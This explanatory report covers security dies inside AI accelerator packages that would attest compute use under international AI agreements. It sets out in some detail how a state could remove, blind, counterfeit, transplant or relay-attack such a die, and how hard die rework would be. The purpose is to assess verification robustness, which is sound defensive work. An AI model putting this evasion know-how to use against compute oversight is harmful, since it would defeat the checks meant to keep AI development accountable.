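# Removing, disabling or replacing the security die inside an AI chip package

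## What is an in-package security die, and why would a state tamper with it?

An AI accelerator is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. It looks like one chip from outside, but it contains several separate pieces of silicon, called dies, that share a base and a cooler. Engineers call the whole assembly a package. A security die would be an additional die in that package, much smaller than the main processor, and would monitor the accelerator and sign reports about its use. An inspector from another country could then check, for instance, that a data centre had kept to an agreed limit on the computing used for any one AI model, without reading the owner's code or data.

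Governments might want such a die because ordinary inspections are hard for them to accept. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) argues that major states will not restrict themselves without some assurance that their rivals are doing the same, that conventional inspection would reveal too many secrets, and that there is no outside body they would all trust to inspect. A device that every side has audited could take the place of a trusted inspector.

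The state under inspection owns the chips and the building they are in. People the inspector does not trust may therefore control the chips' surroundings, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) counts among the severe, unsolved problems of any check that relies on AI chips. With time and a good laboratory, the state might remove the security die, disable it or replace it with a lookalike, and still send reports that pass the inspector's checks. Whether that would work depends on what holds the die in the package and on what a valid report proves.

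### The package, from the bottom up

*2.5D MCM (Multi-chip Module) Technology Development for Advanced Package*, by Yip, Tsai and colleagues, gives the dimensions of a test package that the chip designer MediaTek developed in 2023, which is a fair guide to how these packages are generally built. The lowest layer is the substrate, an organic board 85 mm square with internal wiring. Solder balls spaced 1 mm apart on its underside connect it to the server's circuit board.

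The interposer sits on the substrate. It is a thin wiring layer, often made of silicon, that lets several dies sit side by side and exchange data over very short distances, an arrangement called 2.5D packaging. Copper pillars with solder tips join the interposer to the substrate at a pitch (centre-to-centre spacing) of 150 micrometres. The interposer carries the compute die, which does the AI calculations and here measures 27 by 18 mm, and stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) next to it. Each stack has a base die with several memory dies above it, connected by vertical wires through the silicon. Joints called micro-bumps, at a pitch of 40 micrometres, connect the compute die and the HBM base dies to the interposer.

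Resin fills most of the remaining space. One underfill fills the gap between the dies and the interposer, another fills the gap between the interposer and the substrate, and a moulding compound fills the space between neighbouring dies. Makers add the resin for mechanical reasons. Silicon expands by about 4 parts per million for each degree of warming, the substrate by about 15 and the lower underfill by about 20, so temperature changes strain every joint in the package. MediaTek's package bowed by roughly 200 micrometres in one direction at room temperature and by about 150 in the other at 250 °C, even with a copper ring stiffening its edge. In one version, the lower underfill cracked within 200 temperature cycles, which the engineers fixed by making the interposer thinner and the joints beneath it taller. An attacker trying to remove one small die would have to deal with the same resin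 and bending, in a package not designed for repair.

A cooler sits above the dies, in many designs on top of a metal lid, with a layer of heat-conducting material in between. The lid has no security function, and manufacturers may stop using it. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports a test by the chip manufacturer TSMC in which a package with a lid shed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts of heat and a lidless one shed 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts under the same water cooling.

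### Micro-bumps and hybrid bonds

Two of these kinds of connection matter for a security die. The first is the micro-bump, a tiny metal post capped with solder. The assembler aligns the bumps on one die with the pads on another surface, melts the solder, lets it set, and fills the gap with underfill. Bump pitches have been shrinking. Ahmad and colleagues give 45 micrometres for Intel's Granite Rapids server processor, about 36 for the version that Intel has since validated, and 25 for one under test. Below 25 micrometres, each bump holds so little solder that short circuits and missed connections become much more likely.

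A hybrid bond joins two surfaces directly, without solder. Each surface is an insulator with copper pads set into it. The manufacturer makes both surfaces extremely flat and presses them together so that insulator fuses to insulator and copper to copper. This leaves no gap for underfill to fill. Because there is no molten metal to spill sideways, hybrid-bonded pads can sit closer together than solder bumps.

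Current accelerators use both, in different places. Nvidia's use TSMC's chip-on-wafer-on-substrate (CoWoS) family of packaging processes, as does MediaTek's test package. TechInsights' *NVIDIA Blackwell B200 High Performance Interconnect and Packaging Analysis* (2025) describes a B200 taken from a server, with two very large compute dies and eight HBM stacks in a CoWoS-L package. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges where dies need dense wiring between them, instead of a single large silicon interposer. Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, was moving into mass production in April 2026, and its planned successor, Rubin Ultra, will stay with CoWoS-L, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA’s Rubin Ultra Seen Sticking to Dual-Die Design on Packaging Constraints* (2026). In CoWoS packages, solder micro-bumps attach the compute dies and the memory.

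AMD also stacks dies vertically. TechInsights' *AMD Instinct MI300X Processor Floorplan Analysis* found that the MI300X already had compute dies hybrid-bonded to the dies beneath them, with the whole stack on a silicon interposer. TrendForce reports that in the MI455X of 2026, AMD hybrid-bonds four compute dies onto each of two larger dies that hold cache memory and internal wiring. AMD then uses CoWoS-L to connect those two larger dies to each other, to twelve HBM stacks and to two input-output dies. The package therefore uses hybrid bonds for its vertical connections and solder for its horizontal ones. HBM stacks may also move to hybrid bonding. Ahmad and colleagues describe Samsung's measurements of HBM stacks in which replacing solder with hybrid bonds cut thermal resistance by about 19 per cent.

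A security die beside the compute die would most likely be connected by micro-bumps, while one stacked above or below it could be hybrid-bonded. No published design shows which arrangement would be used.

### The proposal for a guarantee processor

The most developed version of the idea is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which Petrie and colleagues credit to David "davidad" Dalrymple. An early sketch on the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's website, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), called for an auxiliary secure processor that even highly sophisticated physical tampering could not bypass without leaving the computer permanently useless. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, develop this into a design with two components. A guarantee processor collects data about the accelerator's work, checks it against agreed rules and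 signs the result. A secure enclosure protects the processor and the accelerator from physical interference.

Petrie and Aarne leave open where the guarantee processor would sit. It could be a plug-in card, a replacement for the server's network controller, a circuit within another die, or "a standalone chiplet" in future accelerators. A chiplet is a die designed to share a package with others, and this last option is the security die. In the strongest arrangement, which they call an interlock, all data and instructions entering the accelerator must pass through the monitoring component, so it does not have to rely on information from the compute die.

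The security die is separate mainly so that it can be audited. A small, simple processor can have a public design, and inspectors can compare that design with scans of randomly chosen samples. No company would publish the design of its whole accelerator. Chipmakers are also becoming more used to including other companies' dies in their packages. AMD (2024) sets out plans for dies from outside vendors and mentions chiplets that handle their own identification and attestation. In AMD's scheme, however, a central "anchor" die remains the root of trust for the whole package, which is roughly the dependence that a treaty verifier would want to avoid.

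Petrie and Aarne point out that if the guarantee processor were part of the main die, an attacker would find it much harder to alter the signals between the processor and the rest of the chip, and nobody in the supply chain could divert accelerators before the processor was added. A standalone die loses some of both advantages because an attacker can target its edges and joints, and because someone has to attach it during assembly.

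Putting the guarantee logic in memory might be a compromise. Petrie and Aarne consider HBM a promising place for it, since HBM holds the data the accelerator is working on and is difficult to manufacture. When they wrote, HBM had little or no programmable logic, but that is changing. Ahmad and colleagues describe Marvell's custom HBM as having a base die with room for monitoring functions and custom logic, and Nvidia has announced custom HBM for its later Feynman generation. An owner who removed this kind of security die would also lose the memory, and would have to replace a far more complicated part.

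### What a signed report proves

An attestation is a device's signed statement about its identity and state. The security die signs it with the device key, a secret number that no other die shares. A register that the inspector trusts holds the matching public key. Anyone with the public key can check a signature, but producing one requires the device key.

Suppose die number 4117 has device key *k* and registered public key *P*. One exchange would run as follows.

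1. The inspector picks a random number *c*, 256 bits long, and sends it as a challenge.
2. The die puts together a message *m* that contains *c*, its own number, a fingerprint of the software it is running, and the count of operations the accelerator has performed since the last report.
3. The die computes the signature *s* = Sign(*k*, *m*) and returns *m* and *s*.
4. The inspector looks up *P* and computes Verify(*P*, *m*, *s*). The report passes if the signature fits, if *m* contains the right *c*, and if the fingerprint belongs to approved software.

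If the owner changes any digit of the signed count, the signature no longer matches. Reusing last month's report also fails, because it contains last month's challenge. The inspector draws each challenge at random from 2²⁵⁶ possible values, so in practice will never draw the same one twice.

Parts of this already exist in commercial products. Nvidia fuses keys into its H100 accelerator at the factory, and the chip checks its own firmware at start-up and issues attestation reports (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). Nvidia also supplies a table of public keys for offline checks. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne propose that each government monitoring the manufacturing publish its own table, so that anyone could compare them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls serial numbers too easy to defeat and suggests using a private key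 instead, or a physical unclonable function, which derives a fingerprint from random variation in the silicon.

Step 4 shows only that something with access to *k* answered after the inspector sent *c*. It does not show whether that something is the original die, whether it is still in the declared package, or whether the operation count came from the accelerator it is supposed to monitor. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, writes that a verifier can trust such information because of the security properties of the protected hardware that sends it. The checks above therefore depend entirely on the hardware, and a state that can copy the key or feed a genuine die false measurements will pass all of them.

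### Has anyone built one?

Nobody has publicly demonstrated a security die for treaty use. In April 2026, Ansari classed flexHEG-style verification as technically plausible but without a working prototype. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype, but it measures an accelerator's power consumption from outside and is not a die in the package. The H100's attestation comes from the compute chip itself, and at the time of their report Nvidia did not claim it would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) still lists tamper-proof enclosures and monitoring chiplets in memory as proposed solutions.

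Estimates of the wait differ, partly because they measure different things. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that tamper-proof chips would take one to five years and rates their feasibility as medium. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to get new hardware into all leading accelerator designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for older accelerators to stop being useful for frontier work, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. To avoid the wait, MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* proposes leaving the accelerator untrusted and monitoring the cables that run in and out of it.

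The in-package security die does not exist, so all evidence on how hard it would be to swap must come from packages and security chips made for other purposes.

### Covert and overt adversaries

How strong the die must be depends on whether the cheating state minds getting caught. A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to escape detection. Petrie and Aarne class states under a verification agreement as covert adversaries almost by definition, since a government willing to break the rules openly would have no need to forge reports. They imagine that such a state could still be a strong adversary, with hundreds of specialists in a covert programme. They also note that it may have helped design the hardware and could have planted a subtle flaw in it.

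Against this opponent, tamper evidence may be enough. The seal or casing need not stop anyone, so long as an inspector can later see that somebody has been inside. Inspectors need to check only a random sample. Suppose a state has altered 1 per cent of its accelerators and inspectors examine 300 chosen at random. If an altered unit always shows signs of tampering, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent. If it shows them only half the time, the chance is still about 78 per cent. Ansari similarly argues, in general terms, that governance hardware should aim for the kind of assurance that nuclear inspectors provide rather than absolute tamper-proofing.

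But the argument holds only if inspectors can get access to the accelerators. As Petrie and Aarne say, it also requires that the misuse does not have to be stopped at once. If a few months of undeclared training could bring a decisive advantage, the prospect of discovery at the next inspection would deter a state much less.

An overt adversary has decided to break the agreement openly. It might want to train a forbidden model, or it might distrust the die. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state could hide a means of sabotage in such hardware, and a government that feared this would have a motive to remove the die in a crisis. Seals would not deter this adversary, and neither would a die that erases its device key when somebody tampers with it, because a state that has left the agreement no longer needs signatures, only working accelerators. The only technical answer is a device that permanently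 disables the accelerator before the attacker can get round the controls. Such a device is much harder to build than a seal, and Petrie and Aarne concede that nation-states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today.

Only a covert adversary needs to forge reports, since an overt one can just remove or disable the die. The same government could act covertly at first and overtly later. It could secretly develop a method on a few accelerators it had listed as lost, keep sending honest reports about the others, and then use the method on its whole fleet the day it left the agreement.

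## What could an attacker do to the die?

The state could tamper with the die in five ways. It could remove the die, disable it in place, or replace it with a counterfeit (substitution). It could also move the genuine die to other hardware so that it reports on the wrong device (a transplant), or keep a genuine die somewhere convenient and forward the inspector's challenges to it (a relay). These attacks take very different amounts of physical work, only one requires a secret key, and a defence against one may not stop another.

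### Removing or disabling the die

To remove the security die and keep the accelerator working, an attacker has to take it off the package without breaking the compute die, the memory or the wiring underneath. The attacker doesn't need a key, and the security die doesn't have to survive. In the interlock arrangement, removing the die also cuts the only path for data into the accelerator, so the attacker has to build a replacement.

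Once the security die is removed, nothing in the package can sign a response to the inspector's next challenge. Petrie and Aarne suggest that every accelerator send an "all OK" signal at frequent intervals and that somebody investigate each one that fails to send it. But hardware faults can also interrupt the signal. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100 accelerators, which suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days. Meta attributed 78 per cent of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware faults. Not every interruption means a dead accelerator, but with eight or nine interruptions a day, a state cheating in secret could plausibly pass off a few accelerators with missing dies as breakdowns. It would struggle to do so with thousands, or with any at all if inspectors insisted on seeing the broken units. Removal is therefore mostly useful to an adversary willing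 to act openly.

An attacker could disable the die while leaving it attached. If the die stops working completely, the inspector gets no response, just as if it had been removed, but the attacker doesn't have to separate any joints. A single small die is an obvious target. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) raises the same concern about off-switches that rely on an accelerator's firmware, which a sophisticated attacker might defeat at a single point of failure. It proposes embedding thousands of security blocks in the AI chip, each of which would independently check that the use was authorised. That would lose much of the benefit of a separate die because, as Petrie and Aarne point out, security circuits spread deep inside an accelerator are hard for outsiders to audit.

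An attacker could also disable the die more quietly by leaving it able to sign but cutting off or falsifying the signals it measures. The die then signs a report of false readings, and the report passes. This attack needs no key either, and it suits a covert adversary well. The difficulty depends on where the die gets its readings. Petrie and Aarne warn that readings may be easier to fake when the monitoring component is off the main data path, and that a sophisticated attacker might fake memory readings that pass through several other parts first. They leave for future research whether an attacker who could falsify memory readings but not network traffic could still fake the record of a whole workload.

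### Substitution, transplant and relay

Substitution is the most demanding of the five. The attacker has to remove the genuine die and attach a counterfeit that makes working contact at the same joints, without damaging the rest of the package. The counterfeit must then sign with a key whose public half is in the inspector's register. That could be a copy of the original die's key or a new key that somebody has secretly added to the register. Otherwise, the counterfeit fails the first challenge, however closely its silicon resembles the original.

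To copy the original key, the attacker may also have to extract it before the device erases it. The design that Petrie and colleagues describe would erase the key at any attempt to open the enclosure. But if the substitution works, the state can sign whatever it likes. Each copied key covers one accelerator.

In a transplant, the attacker moves the genuine die, with its key still inside, to another accelerator. This is harder than removal in one respect, because the die must still work afterward. Once the die is working on, for example, an idle accelerator of the same model, it measures that accelerator and signs accurate reports of very little activity. The original accelerator then runs unmonitored, provided the attacker can make it run without the die.

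A relay attack forwards the inspector's challenge to a genuine die elsewhere, without altering that die. Suppose a state moves a registered package from its declared rack to a back room and puts an unregistered accelerator in its place. When the inspector sends a challenge to the rack, the state's network passes it to the back room and returns the answer. The attack requires only that the accelerator in the rack have no working die, either because the state removed it or because the accelerator never had one.

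An attacker can also easily combine transplant and relay. A state could declare 1,000 accelerators, remove the security dies from 100 of them, and mount those dies on obsolete hardware. It would then forward the inspector's challenges for the 100 stripped accelerators to the transplanted dies. The inspector would receive 1,000 valid reports, but 100 would describe the obsolete hardware. The state needs all 100 dies to do this because the register ties each key to one numbered die. If the register showed only that a key belonged to *some* genuine die, one die could answer the challenges for all 100 accelerators.

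| Attack | Physical work | Secret needed | What the inspector sees | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Take the die off, intact or not, and keep the accelerator running without it | None | Missing reports | Overt adversary; a covert one only for a few units it can call lost or broken |
| Disabling (die silenced) | Stop the die where it sits and keep the accelerator running | None | Missing reports | As for removal |
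| Disabling (die blinded) | Cut off or falsify the die's measurements but leave it able to sign | None | Valid reports of false readings | Covert adversary |
| Substitution | Take the genuine die off and attach a working counterfeit | A key that the register accepts | Valid reports with whatever content the state chooses | Covert adversary |
| Transplant | Take the die off undamaged, attach it to other hardware, and keep the original accelerator running | None | Valid reports about the wrong device | Covert adversary |
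| Relay | Forward challenges to a genuine die elsewhere; the accelerator in use has no working die | None | Valid reports from the wrong place | Covert adversary |

### Why a valid signature does not prove location

Transplant and relay work because a valid signature proves that someone used the key, not where they used it.

*Bootstrapping Trust in a "Trusted" Platform* (Parno, 2008) describes this problem for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a cheap security chip in ordinary computers that records which software has started and signs the record. The manufacturer supplies a certificate for each TPM's public key, but the certificate shows only that the key belongs to some genuine TPM, not that this TPM is in the user's computer. Malicious software on the user's computer can therefore forward the user's requests to a TPM in the attacker's own machine and return its responses. Parno named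 this the cuckoo attack, after the bird that replaces other birds' eggs with its own.

Parno wrote the argument in predicate logic, starting from six general rules:

1. If the user trusts a person, and that person says a computer is physically secure, then it is physically secure.
2. A TPM on a computer that is not physically secure is untrustworthy.
3. A TPM on a physically secure computer is trustworthy.
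4. A computer with a trustworthy TPM on it is trustworthy.
5. A computer with an untrustworthy TPM on it is untrustworthy.
6. If a computer reports that a particular TPM is on it, then that TPM is on it. In symbols, CompSaysOn(*c*, *t*) → On(*t*, *c*).

Alice trusts herself, and she says that her computer C is physically secure. The attacker has another machine, M, which has a TPM but is not physically secure. Malicious software on C makes C report that M's TPM is on C.

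Alice's computer, C, is physically secure by rule 1. M's TPM is on C by rule 6, so the TPM is trustworthy by rule 3, and C is therefore trustworthy by rule 4. But M's TPM is also on M, which is not physically secure, so the TPM is untrustworthy by rule 2, and C is therefore untrustworthy by rule 5. The rules lead Alice to conclude that her computer both is and is not trustworthy.

Parno blames rule 6, since the other rules only define the problem. Cutting the computer's network connection, the obvious remedy, does not remove the contradiction, because no step of the argument involves a network. An attacker who owns a TPM can extract its key and give it to the malicious software, which can then imitate the TPM without a connection. In this report's terms, the attacker has switched from relay to substitution. Timing the replies did not look promising for the TPMs of 2008 either, because they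 took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times.

One of the repairs that Parno considers is to replace the computer's word with a person's:

TrustedPerson(*p*) ∧ PersonSaysOn(*p*, *t*, *c*) → On(*t*, *c*)

For a treaty register, a monitor whom the inspector trusts could watch die 4117 go into a particular package and record it. The inspector would then be better off than Alice, who had no record of which TPM belonged in her computer. But if the state moved the die after assembly, the entry would be false and every signature would still be valid. A label on the lid would not help much, since an attacker could replace or cover it, as Parno says of barcodes on public computers.

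The inspector is also worse off than Alice, who could vouch for her own machine and whose attacker was somewhere else. Under a treaty, the suspect owns both C and M, so nobody can be the trusted starting point that rule 1 requires. Something physical has to replace Alice's assurance, such as a joint that nobody can undo cleanly or a seal that shows tampering.

Eighteen years later, the commercial products closest to this use have the same gap. Cloud companies rent out confidential virtual machines, which the processor encrypts so that the server's operator cannot read them. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) points out that the attestations from Intel's and AMD's versions certify what code is running but not where. An operator can therefore send a customer a valid attestation while running the work on a machine that the operator can open and probe. Both manufacturers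 exclude active hardware tampering from the attacks they promise to resist. CNAS similarly observed that commercial forms of on-chip governance are not usually meant to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

Researchers are working on fixes, but mostly for customers who trust somebody at the data centre. Rezabek and colleagues tie each attestation to a second signature, from a TPM that the cloud company vouches for. They assume that the company would lose more in reputation and revenue than it could gain by tampering with its own servers. *TEE Anchor* (2026), which also aims to stop attackers from combining evidence from different machines, excludes attackers with physical access to the vouching organisation's machines. These assumptions are sensible for a bank choosing a cloud provider, but a treaty inspector cannot make them, because the data centre's owner is the party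 under suspicion. *PRA-TLS* (2026) detects relays differently, with an encryption key that two programs can both derive only if they run on the same machine, but the inspector would still have to trust that machine's hardware.

### The payment-card case

Criminals have already profited from hiding a second chip alongside a genuine one. *When Organized Crime Applies Academic Results* (Ferradi, Géraud and colleagues, 2015) describes a forensic study of forged payment cards. Each forgery contained the genuine chip from a stolen card and a second chip that relayed messages between it and the shop's terminal, interfering with them when that suited the thieves. According to Softpedia's *X-Ray scans were needed to detect the forged credit cards* (2015), the thieves did not know the cards' PINs.

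The loss was just under €600,000, across about 7,000 transactions with 40 modified cards, according to Ferradi's slides on the case. That is less than €90 a transaction and at most €15,000 a card. The French banks' card association raised the alarm in May 2011, after noticing about a dozen cards stolen in France being used in Belgium. The news site Finextra reports five arrests in 2011 and 2012. It took three months of full-time forensic work to find out what the thieves had done.

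This resembles blinding more than substitution. The genuine chip still worked and its secrets stayed inside it, but the thieves controlled what passed between it and the outside world. Academic researchers had demonstrated the attack in 2010 on a general-purpose circuit board and had remarked that shrinking it was mostly a mechanical problem. The forgeries turned up only a year later.

The case helps show how an attack on an accelerator could work, but it is poor evidence of how difficult the attack would be. A payment card's chip sits in plastic behind a few large contacts, while a security die's joints might be only tens of micrometres apart under hardened resin. The thieves also needed only 40 cards and could expect shops to accept them without X-raying them.

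### Tampering before and after delivery

So far the attacker has been an owner working on a finished package, but a state might get at the die earlier. Published threat lists for multi-die packages cover both stages. *ToSHI* (Vashistha, Rahman and colleagues) lists the foundries that make the dies, the distributors that sell them and the plants that assemble the packages as possible attackers before delivery, and the end user as one afterwards. In its threat model for individual dies, only the company that designs the package is trusted. *AuthenTree* (Tashdid, Farheen and Rahman, 2025) includes even the company responsible for putting the system together as a possible attacker, because it might clone or manipulate the data that identifies each die. That assumption fits a treaty better, since the company could be based in the state under inspection and answer to its government.

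An assembler has a large advantage over an owner because it never has to remove a genuine die. With the proper equipment, it can fit a counterfeit during normal production and throw away the packages that fail. It can also leave the die out. If it helps register the new dies' public keys, it might get a counterfeit's key accepted from the start and so not need to copy a genuine die's key. Vashistha and colleagues also warn that a hostile assembly plant could build malicious circuits into an active interposer (one that contains transistors as well as wiring), and that such changes may be very hard to find afterwards. An altered interposer might prevent a genuine security die from detecting what it is meant to monitor.

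Several of the counterfeits on their list would matter differently for the security die. A cloned die is a copy of someone else's design, which normally takes a lot of reverse engineering. The security die's design is public, so a forger could start from the published files. An overproduced die is one the foundry makes beyond the number ordered. It would be physically identical to a genuine die, and only its lack of a registered key would distinguish it.

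Only some states could tamper at this stage. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and TSMC manufactures them. A state that buys from abroad would have to corrupt another country's factory, possibly while rival governments monitor production. A state with its own packaging plants could tamper much more easily. One that helped design the hardware could introduce a weakness even earlier, and Petrie and Aarne give the example of an enclosure deliberately made vulnerable to one kind of laser attack. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews countermeasures to attacks from design through manufacturing and concludes that none gives enough protection by itself.

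Tampering before delivery requires the state to commit early, perhaps years before it knows whether it will want to cheat. An owner can wait, and has privacy and plenty of identical units to practise on, but has to start from a finished package. Vashistha and colleagues do not expect many people to extract single dies from packages, because the work takes considerable effort and sophisticated methods and may break the die. However, they have in mind counterfeiters who want to resell the part at a profit. A state that wanted to train a forbidden AI model could accept ruining many dies while it learned.

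## Can a die joined by micro-bumps be removed and replaced?

Solder melts again when heated, so in principle an attacker can lift off a die attached by micro-bumps and solder another in its place. Technicians routinely do this with larger parts on circuit boards. But nobody seems to have published a demonstration on a finished AI accelerator, with the resin already set and the rest of the package still working afterwards. The available evidence comes from circuit-board repair, chip manufacturing, laboratories that take chips apart and, since 2025, reports of smugglers using heat to recover memory from packages.

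### What counts as success

A report that somebody has "removed a die" can describe three quite different achievements.

Removing a die is easiest when the goal is only to study it, because neither the accelerator nor the memory has to work afterwards and the laboratory can cut through whatever is in the way. For example, TechInsights' *High Bandwidth Memory in NVIDIA HGX B300* examines a Micron memory stack from an Nvidia server, from its joints with the interposer up through twelve layers of memory, and reports details such as the spacing of the connections.

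Extracting a die in working order is harder, although the rest of the package can still be discarded, as a salvager would do. A transplant requires at least a working die, because the security die must keep signing in its new package.

An attacker who replaces the security die needs the package to work afterwards with the new die in it. The old die can be destroyed in the process, but the compute die, the interposer, every memory stack and thousands of other joints have to survive. A laboratory could be excellent at taking packages apart and still be unable to get one working again.

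### Rework on a circuit board

The nearest everyday equivalent is the repair of wafer-level packages, which are dies mounted on ordinary circuit boards by solder balls attached directly to one face, with no substrate of their own. I-Connect007's *Rework and Reball Challenges for Wafer Level Packages* describes how engineers take a suspect package off a board for testing. They clear away any heat spreader, glue and underfill, detach the package, remove the old solder and attach new solder balls. According to the article, it is increasingly difficult on crowded boards to heat one part without heating its neighbours, and a die without a substrate is easier to damage.

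The engineers completed the rework successfully, according to the study's conclusion in SMT Magazine (2017). One problem was chipping at the edges of the die, which could hide the fault they were looking for or cause a new one during testing. I-Connect007 therefore recommends a second inspection after the rework to check that it caused no damage.

Microchip's *Rework*, a chip manufacturer's guidance for its customers, describes an ordinary repair in which the technician removes the failed part, cleans the board and fits a new part. Replacing a soldered die without damaging what surrounds it is therefore routine at this scale. However, Microchip advises against using a removed part in a finished product, and a state planning a transplant would have to reuse the removed die.

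Smaller gaps make all of this harder, even on boards. In *Lead-Free Rework Process for Chip Scale Packages*, Gowda, Srihari and Primavera write that the low clearance under small packages makes both rework and inspection more difficult. Solder joints on boards are usually several tenths of a millimetre apart. The micro-bumps in MediaTek's test package are 40 micrometres apart, about a tenth of that, and a joint scaled down tenfold in every direction contains a thousandth as much solder.

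### Reaching the die and getting it off

The attacker first removes the cooler, the heat-conducting material and the lid, if there is one, and then the moulding compound between the dies. Failure-analysis laboratories regularly clear moulding compound when they look for defects, but the attacker has to clear it from around one die without damaging the memory next to it. Yip and colleagues describe HBM stacks with a similar material, epoxy moulding compound, around the sides of their memory dies. A method that removes the compound between two dies could easily remove some from the stack as well.

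The moulding compound also helps to hold the package in shape. Yip and colleagues compared a package with four memory stacks on each interposer with a version in which plain silicon filler dies replaced two of the stacks. The version with fillers bowed 27 per cent more at room temperature. A security die would be much smaller than a memory stack, so a missing patch of resin or a slightly thicker counterfeit die should matter less, but bowing is sensitive enough to a package's design that engineers simulate it before they build.

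Underfill is probably the bigger obstacle. Heat softens solder, but ordinary underfill sets permanently, like epoxy glue, and grips the die across its whole underside. On a board, a technician can often clear it from the edges of a part that has open space around it. In an accelerator package, it fills a very thin gap beneath closely spaced dies, and the resin under one die may continue under the next. If the attacker pulls on the die before all the underfill has released, the die may snap, which is tolerable if the attacker plans to replace it. The resin may also tear pads and wiring off the interposer, which would ruin the package. The interposers that Yip and colleagues tested were only 100 micrometres thick, or 50 in the improved version.

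The heat can also damage neighbouring parts. The lead-free solders at different levels of a package melt at fairly similar temperatures, so heat that frees the security die can soften the joints under the memory or beneath the interposer. The whole package bends as it heats, and in MediaTek's package the amount of bending changed by nearly nine times the micro-bump spacing between cool and hot. The movement under a single small die would be far less. An attacker could try heating only one corner, but the hot and cold parts of the package would then pull against each other.

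### Attaching a replacement

Removal leaves old solder and bits of resin on the interposer's pads. Technicians routinely clean pads on circuit boards, but when pads are 40 micrometres apart, leftover solder can connect two of them, and rough cleaning can strip off the metal that the new solder has to stick to. Each time the solder melts, more of its tin also reacts with copper to form a brittle compound, and a micro-bump contains little tin to begin with.

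The attacker then has to place the new die on the pads, which is harder than it was for the factory. In chip-on-wafer-on-substrate packaging, the factory attaches the dies while the interposer is still part of a flat silicon wafer, then cuts the interposer out and mounts it on the organic substrate. The attacker has to place a die on an interposer that is already attached to a bowed substrate, in a narrow space between other dies.

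Even the factory has little room for error. *Assembly challenges and approaches for 2.5D chiplet based system* describes engineers measuring bump heights and testing how well the bumps resist sideways force before they place any dies. In Semiconductor Engineering's *What Goes Wrong In Advanced Packages*, Chet Lenox of the inspection-equipment maker KLA says bump heights must become more uniform as the spacing shrinks. Uneven pads would cause the same problem as uneven bumps, because some joints would not touch.

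Some rough arithmetic gives an idea of how much the spacing matters. Take a part 5 mm square with joints in a regular grid beneath it. At a spacing of 0.4 mm, about 150 joints fit. At 40 micrometres, about 15,600 do. If each new joint has a probability *p* of being bad, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them are good is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 in 10,000:

- on the board, 0.9999¹⁵⁰ ≈ 98.5 per cent;
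- in the package, 0.9999¹⁵⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 21 per cent.

To match the board's 98.5 per cent, the attacker would need no more than about one bad joint in a million.

These numbers are only illustrative. Some joints duplicate each other, particularly those that carry power, so a die can often lose a few and still work. But joints don't fail independently, because one speck of dirt or a slight tilt can spoil hundreds at once.

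The attacker can also make the job easier by using a new die that needs fewer working connections. A counterfeit that only has to sign false reports needs power and a path to the outside, but not the connections that carried the genuine die's measurements. This shortcut helps much less against an interlock, because the counterfeit has to carry the accelerator's full data traffic. A large share of its joints then have to work at full speed, so sloppy rework is less likely to succeed.

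### Refilling and testing

After placing the new die, the attacker has to put resin back under and around it. The resin under the die, called underfill, has to flow past any remaining old resin and fill the whole gap without leaving bubbles. A mistake here may cause no trouble for weeks, until repeated heating and cooling opens a crack.

New, professionally built packages can fail this way, as one version of MediaTek's did. When the engineers cut open the failed units, they found the cracks mostly where the joints beneath the interposer were too short. In their simulation, reducing the joint height from 90 to 60 micrometres raised the stress at the interposer's corner by 16 per cent. Cracks in the underfill could also spread into the substrate. The corrected design had to withstand 1,000 temperature cycles, 264 hours of hot, humid air and 1,000 hours of hot storage. An attacker can skip these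 tests, but accelerators in a data centre still have to run hot for months.

A quick electrical test would not settle the matter. Ben Meihack of Onto Innovation, another maker of inspection equipment, points out in Semiconductor Engineering that such a test shows only that a chip works in its present, unstressed state. A crack in the side of a die, for example, can have no effect on performance until the stress of a later assembly step makes it spread, ruining both the die and the package. Rework exposes the parts to that stress a second time.

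If one joint among thousands is bad, an attacker might learn only that the package doesn't work. *EOTPR Fine pitch probing for die-to-die interconnect failure analysis* explains that connections between dies are difficult to check because engineers can't reach them directly from the substrate. Its technique can locate a fault along such a connection, but someone first has to expose the bumps for probing.

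### Are there any published yields?

No yield appears to have been published for replacing a die on a finished, underfilled accelerator, or for replacing one at 40 micrometres on an interposer that has not yet been underfilled. The second figure would at least give a starting point.

Manufacturers do replace dies during assembly, because a module with one bad die and several good ones is expensive to throw away. There is commercial interest in making replacement easier, even for hybrid bonds, for which Adeia's *Reworkable Die-to-Wafer Hybrid Bonding Processes Enable Higher-Yield Semiconductor Integration* promotes a rework process. But the best time to replace a die is before the resin goes in. If a manufacturer published success rates from that stage, they would probably overstate the chances of an attacker, who has to start after the resin has set.

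The lack of a figure is only weak evidence that the job is impossible. A manufacturer can discard a finished package that fails, few other people have had a legitimate reason to try, and a government that had succeeded would keep quiet about it.

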